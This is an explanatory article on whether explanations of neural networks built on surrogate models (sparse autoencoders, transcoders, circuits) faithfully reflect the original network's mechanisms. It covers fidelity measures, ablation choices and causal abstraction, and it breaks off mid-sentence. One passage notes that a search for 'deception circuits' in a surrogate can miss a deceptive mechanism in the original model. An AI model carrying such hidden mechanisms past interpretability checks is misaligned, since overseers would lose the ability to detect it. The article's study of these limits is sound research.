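# How faithful are explanations of neural networks that are built on surrogate models?

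## What is a surrogate model, and why explain one instead of the original?

A surrogate model is a simpler or more readable model that researchers study in place of the neural network they want to understand, which is called the original model. For example, if a bank uses a large network to score loan applications, an analyst can train a small decision tree to give nearly the same scores and then explain the tree, which fits on a page. Researchers do much the same with language models, using far more elaborate surrogates. The resulting explanation describes the surrogate, and it holds for the original only if the surrogate works the same way.

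People explain a surrogate instead of the original network because the original is so hard to interpret. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and no one decides what a given number inside the network is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the internal steps by which networks reach their outputs, and much of this work now uses surrogates. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists as an open problem how to tell whether a surrogate has learned the original's mechanisms or only its behaviour.

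"Surrogate" usually means a model that one can run and whose outputs one can compare with the original's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any explanation of a network, which it treats as a simplified description fitted to the network to answer chosen questions about it.

### What a transformer's layers do

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input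 from the stream ("reads") and adds its output back in ("writes"). Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, attention can fetch the word that followed the first "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalization, layer $\ell$ computes

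$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Every layer adds to the stream, so the stream's final state is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, and we can ask how much each part contributed. An MLP's contribution is harder to explain, because thousands of neurons inside it switch on and off depending on the input, and there is no obvious way to summarize their joint effect. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied toy models without MLPs, and called that a major weakness of their work.

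### Why single neurons are hard to read

Explaining a network one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

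The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property, such as "this is Korean text", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network represented only the two most important ones. When features were rarely active, it represented more than two, using overlapping directions.

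A smaller example shows why this is useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features, each present with probability $p$, stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only the first is present, $h$ is 1, and if only the second is present, $h$ is −1. Applying ReLU to $h$ recovers the first feature, and applying it to $-h$ recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. That happens with probability $p^2$, so if each feature appears in one input out of a hundred, the scheme fails on one input in ten thousand. Sparse features can therefore share space with few errors. The nonlinearity is important, because the best purely linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

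Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also occur when features do not overlap. For example, if two features are at right angles but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features.

### What a sparse dictionary offers

If features are sparse directions that share neurons, one might recover them by looking for a set of directions such that a few of them, added together, rebuild each activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and points out that the task is an old one, sparse dictionary learning. The tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes an activation vector $h$, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

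$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}z, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, so that most entries of $z$ are zero on any given token. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the dictionary. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and guess what it stands for. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and many were far easier to name than the neurons.

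A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the next MLP turns them into new ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP and helps to activate a feature after it. One can establish that link on a particular input, but this doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays off for some inputs with Polish surnames. The connection runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an answer for one input does not carry over to the next.

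Their remedy is the transcoder. It looks almost exactly like a sparse autoencoder, with one change to the training target: it receives the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output. The loss becomes

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Replacing the MLP with the trained transcoder makes the connections between features simple. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later one is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the input, so one can compute $d_i \cdot e_j$ from the weights without running any text. A similar calculation on one feature from the first MLP of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, gave the tokens that most directly activate it: "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues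 concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames.

This makes the explanation easier to read, but as Shi and colleagues note, the fixed number belongs to the transcoder. It describes the original MLP only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it, and no one has a bound on the error that this approximation introduces into these contributions.

### Modelling what is there and modelling how it works

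Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, argued in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (August 2025) that the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was a shift from modelling representation (what the activations contain) to modelling computation (how the network produces its outputs), and that the two carry different risks. He thinks the field underrated the size of this step.

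Olah says many flaws in a dictionary can be forgiven when the goal is to study representation. A dictionary is a choice of coordinates for the activations. If its features reconstruct the activations and each has a clear meaning, it is a valid description of what the activations contain, though other descriptions may be just as valid. Its coordinates may be awkward for studying the computation, but Olah says "you won't be misled".

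Olah's point does not imply that the network uses the features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which have no learned mechanism for the features to belong to. So a readable dictionary is weak evidence about mechanism, and Olah's point holds only if we treat the dictionary as no more than that.

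A description of a computation is a claim about its mechanism, and it can be false even when every number matches. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and slots each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and interleaves them. Both return the same sorted list. Someone who studied merge sort to explain a program that runs insertion sort would report a cutting step that never happens and miss the slotting. A transcoder can likewise reproduce an MLP's output on ordinary text by a different method, and the two may give different outputs on unusual text.

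Olah also gives the best reason for optimism. If two sorting programs had to match in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. A transcoder has to meet a somewhat similar requirement, because it replaces one step of the network and is trained by comparing its result with the original's activations. It therefore has much less room to diverge from the original's computation than a surrogate that only has to match the final answer. But it can still diverge, even within a single layer, as Olah shows with a toy case. He describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. The possibility of divergence follows from logic alone, but experiments are needed to measure how often the transcoders people actually use diverge, and by how much.

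### The explanation chain

A typical study builds a surrogate of the original model, explains the surrogate, and then describes that explanation in words. This sequence is the explanation chain, and each step can lose information.

Replacing the original model with a surrogate loses whatever the surrogate fails to reproduce. The surrogate can also use a different mechanism without producing any numerical difference, as in the sorting case.

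Explaining the surrogate loses further detail, because the surrogate is itself too large to understand in full. When Dunefsky and colleagues trace what drives a feature, they keep only the largest contributions at each step and discard the rest. This can remove many small contributions that matter together. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

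Putting the result into words loses more detail. "Polish surnames" is a fair summary of the five tokens above, but it is narrower than the feature, because "-oglu" is a Turkish ending and "-chenko" a Ukrainian one. Barez and colleagues add that such labels reflect partly subjective human choices, and that several descriptions can fit the same observed causal relationships.

The link from original to surrogate is the easiest to forget. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied in place of a human patient. A mouse is obviously not a patient, but a surrogate is designed to be indistinguishable from the original on some chosen measure, so people often don't notice the substitution. For the same reason, a good score on that measure is poor evidence that the mechanisms match.

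A mismatch can lead to two kinds of error. A surrogate *hides* a mechanism when it omits a step that the original performs, and *invents* one when it shows a step that the original lacks. One surrogate can do both, as merge sort does when it stands in for insertion sort.

A surrogate that hides a step in the original's computation is probably a worse problem for safety work than one that invents a step. Researchers can check an invented step by intervening on the original, but nothing prompts them to look for a hidden one. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who search a surrogate for "deception circuits" and find none. This doesn't show that the original has none, because the original may compute the same outputs differently, and its deception mechanism, if it has one, may have no counterpart in the surrogate.

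### Four families of surrogate

*Linear approximations* replace the network with a weighted sum. LIME, a widely used method, makes small changes to one input, records how the network's output responds, and fits a linear model to the results. The model's weights are the explanation of that single decision. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) stresses that such an explanation is strictly local, and that it describes how sensitive the output is to the input but omits the network's internal steps. Other linear surrogates start from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that measure how each output changes with each input.

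Some surrogate models are trained to imitate the original's outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) writes the general problem as $\min_{g} L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$, where $g$ is a model of some readable kind, such as a decision tree or rule list, $L$ measures how much it differs from the original $h$, and $R$ measures its complexity. A stricter version requires $g(x) = h(x)$ for every input in the domain of interest, which can be very hard to compute. Another approach uses an existing model as the surrogate instead of training one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies when an open language model can serve to explain a closed one, and warns that two models can produce matching outputs even when different parts of the input drive them.

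*Simplified or pruned versions* keep part of the original and remove or compress the rest. The best-known kind is the circuit, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes as the minimal subgraph of a model's computation that explains its behaviour on a given task. Because a circuit consists of the original's own parts, there is one fewer way for it to show a mechanism the original lacks, but it can still easily leave out a mechanism the original has. Networks often contain several routes to the same answer, and sometimes removing a component changes nothing because another route compensates. A circuit that keeps only one of these routes can therefore match the original on every test prompt.

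*Transcoder-based replacements* swap the MLPs for transcoders and keep the rest of the network. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report on an 18-layer language model, uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. It presents the results as attribution graphs that show which features influenced which others on one prompt. Of the four families, this one gives the most detailed picture of intermediate steps. But those steps run through features learned for the surrogate, so each step needs to be checked against the original network before it counts as part of that network's mechanism.

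## How is faithfulness measured at each step?

Researchers compare a surrogate with the original model in roughly six ways. In the weakest comparisons, they check only whether the final answers match. In the strictest, they change a value inside both models and compare the effects. This most directly tests mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original. The weaker comparisons measure fidelity, a numerical agreement between the two models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that treating fidelity as faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

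Insertion sort and merge sort violate this assumption. A smaller example shows which measures can detect such a difference. Suppose a network takes two inputs, each either 1 or −1. The first, $x_1$, records whether a text is in French, and the second, $x_2$, records whether it comes from a French website. The two are always equal in the available data. The original network uses only the language, computing $f = x_1$, while the surrogate uses only the website, computing $g = x_2$. Each answers "yes" with a probability that rises with its output, $1/(1+e^{-f})$ for the original and $1/(1+e^{-g})$ for the surrogate. One can work out all six measures for this pair by hand.

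### Comparing outputs

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. For a language model, an answer is usually the next token. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the original and the surrogate give on input $i$, then

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_y p_i(y) = \arg\max_y q_i(y)\big].$$

This ignores confidence. An original that gives "yes" a probability of 90% agrees perfectly with a surrogate that gives it 51%. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution:

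$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) = \sum_y p_i(y)\,\log\frac{p_i(y)}{q_i(y)},$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the 90% and 51% pair it is about 0.35, using natural logarithms. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives 0.49, so a reported KL means little unless one knows the order. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction: probabilities of 51% and 49% put different answers first, but the KL divergence between them is below 0.001.

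Both measures are confounded because two good models agree on many inputs simply by being right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of "student" networks trained to imitate a "teacher", controls for this with a second student trained in the same way on an independent teacher. If the second student matches the first teacher about as well as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence, not successful imitation.

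In the French example, top-1 agreement is 100% and the KL divergence is zero.

### Comparing activations

When a surrogate imitates an internal layer, researchers can compare activations instead of final answers. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $h_i$ is the original's activation vector, $\hat h_i$ the surrogate's version and $\bar h$ the average of the $h_i$, then

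$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|h_i - \hat h_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i - \bar h\|^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. FVU can also exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes.

A low FVU can coexist with poor reconstruction of most of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers the case where one direction accounts for most of the variance. If that direction's share is $w$, the total splits exactly into two parts:

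$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\parallel} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\perp},$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\parallel}$ is the error along the dominant direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\perp}$ the error in all the others. Suppose that $w$ is 0.95 and the surrogate gets the dominant direction exactly right. Then a total FVU of 3%, which looks excellent, means that 60% of the variance in every other direction is missing.

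FVU also weights errors by their size rather than their effect on the output, so it can rank surrogates differently from KL. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a lightly corrected selection of a model's own neurons scored better than transcoders on KL but worse on FVU.

In the example, each model's only activation is its output, so the FVU is zero. The surrogate gets a perfect score on all the measures so far.

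### Comparing what the output depends on

An attribution measures how much one part of the input contributed to the output. A simple way to get one is to remove the part and record the change. *Surrogate Fidelity* does this for both models and then computes the squared correlation between the two sets of changes, over all inputs and all parts:

$$\Delta_f(x,j) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j), \qquad F_{\mathrm{attr}} = r^2(\Delta_f, \Delta_g).$$

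In the example, suppose that removing a number means setting it to zero, which is its average if French texts make up half the data. Removing $x_1$ changes the original's output by $x_1$ but not the surrogate's, and removing $x_2$ changes the surrogate's output by $x_2$ but not the original's. The squared correlation is zero, so this measure detects the difference that the first three missed. The effect is milder in real models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*'s sentence-removal tests on yes-or-no reading questions, every pair of language models agreed less on attributions than on predictions.

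A squared correlation ignores scale and sign, so a surrogate would still score 1 if its attributions matched the model's with every sign flipped. A larger limitation is that input attributions show which parts of the input matter but not what the model does with them.

The Jacobian gets closer to the computation, especially for a single layer. Olah proposes measuring the squared difference between the Jacobians of the original MLP and its transcoder:

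$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. His reason for choosing Jacobians is that a network's weights contain arbitrary detail. One can reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, and the layer still computes the same thing. For a ReLU layer the Jacobian at a given input is

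$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i^{\mathrm{out}} (w_i^{\mathrm{in}})^{\top},$$

where $w_i^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_i^{\mathrm{out}}$ are neuron $i$'s input and output weights. Neither change affects this sum. It also records which neurons were active together.

Full Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, but one can estimate the squared Frobenius norm of their difference without writing out either matrix. If the entries of a random vector $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\|(J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}})v\|^2$ equals that squared norm on average.

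Shabalin and Piotrowski use the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, treating each matrix as one long vector. For a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, they got about 0.3, so even the best rescaled copy of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only about 9% of the squared size of the MLP's. It is hard to know what a good score would be, because Olah does not think a perfect match is desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A good surrogate should probably leave out the small ones.

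In the example, the Jacobians are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their squared difference is 2 and their cosine is 0.

Jacobians describe only the effect of very small changes, which Shabalin and Piotrowski list as a limitation of their own test. Suppose a layer computes $x$ and its surrogate computes the smaller of $x$ and 2. As long as the data stay below 2, the outputs and slopes match exactly. If someone sets $x$ to 5, the original gives 5 and the surrogate gives 2. Jacobians can also match when the outputs do not, for example if the surrogate is off by a constant. The ordering of these measures from weak to strict is therefore only approximate.

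### Comparing responses to interventions

The strictest test changes an internal value in the original, makes the corresponding change in the surrogate, and compares the results. "Corresponding" requires a translation between the two models' internal states, usually written $\tau$. In simplified form, the error for an intervention $\mu$ is

$$\text{error}(\mu) = D\big(S(\tau(\mu)),\ \tau(M(\mu))\big),$$

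where $M(\mu)$ is the state of the original after the intervention, $S(\tau(\mu))$ is the state of the surrogate after the translated intervention, and $D$ is some measure of difference. *Circuit Tracing* defines mechanistic faithfulness in this way, as the extent to which two models respond alike to perturbations. Its local replacement models, which are built from transcoders for a single prompt, did reasonably well one layer after a perturbation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded over later layers.

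Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example are internal values computed by an earlier layer. If we set $x_1$ to −1 for a French text from a French website and leave $x_2$ unchanged, the original's output switches to "no" while the surrogate's stays "yes".

But not every intervention would reveal this. A common technique, the interchange intervention, replaces internal values with those from a run on a different input. If the experimenter copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, they still coincide, and the two models respond identically. The intervention has to break the correlation that the surrogate relies on, and in a real network no one knows beforehand which correlation that is.

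The best evidence for preferring interventions comes from *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026). They built ten systems with known correct explanations, made deliberately broken versions, and checked whether each of more than thirty metrics could tell them apart. Only metrics based on interventions did so reliably, and only if the interventions also covered the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. A popular metric that checks only final outputs after interchange interventions is known to give a perfect score in some cases where the intermediate steps are wrong. However, Méloux and colleagues constructed the translation $\tau$ by hand for each system. In a trained network, researchers have to find it, and a poor translation could make a good surrogate fail.

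Once researchers have a translation, they still have to decide which interventions to try, how to measure similarity, and whether to report the average or the worst case. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats all three as choices that depend on the application. A safety-critical use might require a perfect match on some class of inputs, while a rough match would be enough for other uses.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

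Researchers measure top-1 agreement on different prompts, so scores from different papers can't always be compared directly. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer network had a top-1 agreement of 50%, measured on varied text and only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, measured on prompts from the particular task under study. That paper also computes KL over only the top 100 logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities), so its KL values are not comparable with ones computed over the full vocabulary.

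Baselines vary too. Many scores place the surrogate on a scale between a baseline and the original. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this with the next-token loss, a measure of prediction error:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where the baseline is the loss after replacing the layer's activations with their average. Suppose the original's loss is 3.0 and the surrogate's is 3.3. If the baseline loss is 9.0, the surrogate recovers 95%. If it is 5.0, the same surrogate recovers 85%. A very damaging baseline makes every surrogate look good.

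Reconstruction error has a similar problem, since some researchers divide it by the variance of the activation and others by its squared size. If an activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, always predicting 10 gives an error of 100% of the variance but only about 1% of the squared size.

Scores for circuits usually have the same form as loss recovered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines circuit faithfulness as

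$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average performance on a task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Here the type of ablation affects both the circuit's performance and the baseline.

### How the type of ablation changes the score

An ablation has to replace the value it removes with something. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Mean ablation uses the average value over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from another input, often a "corrupted" version of the prompt with the crucial word changed. Both methods preserve whatever is constant across the inputs and remove only what varies.

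*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much ablation choices matter. It listed six that a researcher has to make, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven earlier works it reviewed had made all the same choices.

The main test case was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score expressed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" with only the circuit intact as a percentage of the full model's preference. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. Ablating connections instead of components gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis. Scores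 were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at only selected positions.

The result also changed depending on whether scores were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives 85%, while dividing first and then averaging gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with even more extreme scores, in the tens of thousands of percent.

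Miller and colleagues argue against treating one ablation method as correct and the rest as mistakes. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three automatic circuit-finding methods, once adjusted to ablate connections, recovered the correct circuit perfectly by the resample-ablation standard but imperfectly by the zero-ablation standard. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, so choosing an ablation method partly means choosing which question to answer.

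Later work has mostly responded by standardizing or by testing several ablations, and the sensitivity remains:

- The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives everyone the same evaluation framework, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition held on it. This makes scores comparable, though it can't show that the shared choices are the right ones.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested methods for finding backup components, which take over when others fail, under four kinds of ablation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard method scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. The proposed method stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, so some conclusions do survive a change of ablation.
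- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used interchange ablation throughout and then tried mean ablation as a check. On a task about completing Python documentation, circuits from two models fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one from a third model still scored 0.92.
- Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared keeping only a circuit's own connections with the looser practice of keeping every outgoing connection of any component from which a circuit connection starts. The looser practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

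*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, which it acknowledges is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires, among other things, replacing activations with those from other inputs instead of an average. In early experiments, meeting even this one requirement was much harder. A high circuit score under mean ablation is therefore decent evidence that the circuit carries the information that varies across the chosen prompts, but not of much more.

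### Is faithfulness more than agreement on every input?

Researchers also disagree about what these measures should capture. The disagreement came up in an online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues. One reader argued that faithfulness is about inputs outside the data used to study the model, and that an unfaithful circuit matters only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about what the model will do on them. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but thought this was not enough. Like the two sorting programs, two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but compute the answer differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

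Both sides would call the surrogate in the French example unfaithful, because it gives the wrong answer when given a French text from a German website, so that example does not settle the disagreement. Lange's example is harder. If two models agree on every possible input, their input attributions agree too, and so do the Jacobians of their outputs with respect to their inputs (where these exist), since both depend only on how inputs map to outputs. Only a test of the models' internal steps can distinguish them. To compute 12 × 13, repeated addition passes through 24, while the school method passes through 36 and 120. Changing the 24 partway through changes the first model's answer, but the second model has no such step to change.

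Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is only to predict behaviour, the reader has a good point, because a wrong account of the steps does no harm if it never leads to a wrong prediction. But people also use explanations to decide which component to remove or adjust, and then the steps matter even if the unmodified models agree on every input. The steps also matter because no one can test a language model on every input, and evidence that a surrogate works the same way as the model is one of the few reasons to trust it on untested inputs. In practice, both sides should want much the same experiments, and would disagree mainly about a surrogate that passed every test on new inputs but failed one on its internals.

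Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the stricter view. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same internal steps. Their formal definition measures how closely the explanation's intermediate activations match the model's at each layer on a given data distribution. Taken literally, this is too weak for their purpose. The surrogate in the French example satisfies the definition because every activation matches on all the data, even though the surrogate reads the wrong variable. To exclude that surrogate, the definition would also have to cover interventions that set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to different values.

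## If every step is accurate, is the whole chain accurate?

A chain of accurate steps is not always accurate as a whole. Researchers usually test the steps separately, with one score for how well the surrogate matches the original model and another for how well the explanation matches the surrogate. If both steps are exact, the whole chain is exact. If they are only approximate, whether the two scores limit the overall error depends on the measure. KL divergence and correlation, two of the most common measures, give a weak guarantee or none.

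### Exact steps

The relevant theory is causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The simple model is exact if every permitted intervention has the same effect on it as on the detailed model, after translating between the two models' variables.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this into a definition. A causal model $X$ gives a probability distribution over its variables for every permitted intervention $i$. Let $\tau$ translate states of $X$ into states of a simpler model $Y$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. Then $Y$ is an exact transformation of $X$ if

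$$\tau\big(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every permitted } i.$$

Every intervention in $Y$ must also have at least one counterpart in $X$, and if one intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation.

A chain of exact transformations is itself exact. Suppose $Z$ is an exact transformation of $Y$, with translations $\tau'$ and $\omega'$. Making intervention $i$ in $X$ and translating once gives $Y$'s distribution under $\omega(i)$. Translating again gives $Z$'s distribution under $\omega'(\omega(i))$. So $Z$ is an exact transformation of $X$, and the same argument works for a chain of any length.

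Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol as an example of an invalid simplification. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but got conflicting results about whether raising it was harmful or beneficial. The total is the sum of LDL, which increases the risk, and HDL, which reduces it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. A surrogate feature that combined two signals with opposite effects would have the same defect.

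### When approximate errors add up

Few surrogates are exact. For approximate ones, the most useful property a measure can have is the triangle inequality. If $M$ is the original, $S$ the surrogate and $E$ the explanation, it says

$$d(M,E) \le d(M,S) + d(S,E).$$

The top-1 disagreement across a whole chain is at most the sum of the disagreements at each step. Suppose the surrogate ranks the same token first as the original model on 97% of prompts, and the explanation's predictions agree with the surrogate's on 95% of the same prompts. The explanation can differ from the original only on prompts where it differs from the surrogate or the surrogate differs from the original. Those make up at most 5% + 3% = 8% of prompts, so the explanation and the original agree on at least 92%.

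This works only if both tests use the same inputs. If the 97% comes from news articles and the 95% from code, the two figures don't guarantee any accuracy for the whole chain on either kind of text. For example, the surrogate might be wrong on all of the code. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this dependence on inputs explicit by defining an abstraction's error relative to a stated set of environments and interventions.

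The interventions must also match. Suppose someone tests one link with diets that raise LDL and the next with diets that raise HDL. Both count as "raised total cholesterol", but the two errors together don't measure the chain's accuracy for any single diet. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, therefore require the modeller to state how to carry out each high-level intervention at the lower level. Allowing only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL makes the error smaller, but the result then covers only those diets.

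The translation from surrogate to explanation must also not enlarge differences, because any error in the surrogate passes through it. If the translation doubles distances, an error of 1 becomes an error of 2. Rischel and Weichwald show that composition can fail in this way even with a measure that obeys the triangle inequality.

When these conditions hold, researchers can check each model against the one before it and add up the errors. Otherwise they have to test every new simplification against the original. For a large language model, that could take much more work, because researchers built the surrogate to have something easier to study.

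### Two air conditioners

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, and Rischel and Weichwald show how much this can matter. In their example, two air conditioners, $A_1$ and $A_2$, affect the temperature $T$ of a room. Each has settings from 1 to 100, chosen independently and uniformly in normal operation, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model $M$,

$$P(T=n) \propto \begin{cases} 1/n^2 & \text{if } A_1 = 100 \text{ and } A_2 = 100,\\ 1/n^3 & \text{if } A_1 = 100 \text{ and } A_2 \neq 100,\\ 1/100^n & \text{if } A_1 \neq 100. \end{cases}$$

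The first simplification, $M'$, removes the influence of $A_2$ on the temperature and otherwise stays as close to $M$ as possible. The second, $M''$, removes the influence of $A_1$ too. With both air conditioners set to 100, the KL divergence between the temperature predictions is 0.22 from $M$ to $M'$ and 0.39 from $M'$ to $M''$. The divergence from $M$ to $M''$ is 1.52, well above the sum of the two, 0.61.

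The final model is badly wrong. $M$ predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, while $M''$ does so in only about 1.2%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its definitions give 1.2%.)

The cause is the way KL divergence weights its terms. The overall divergence splits into

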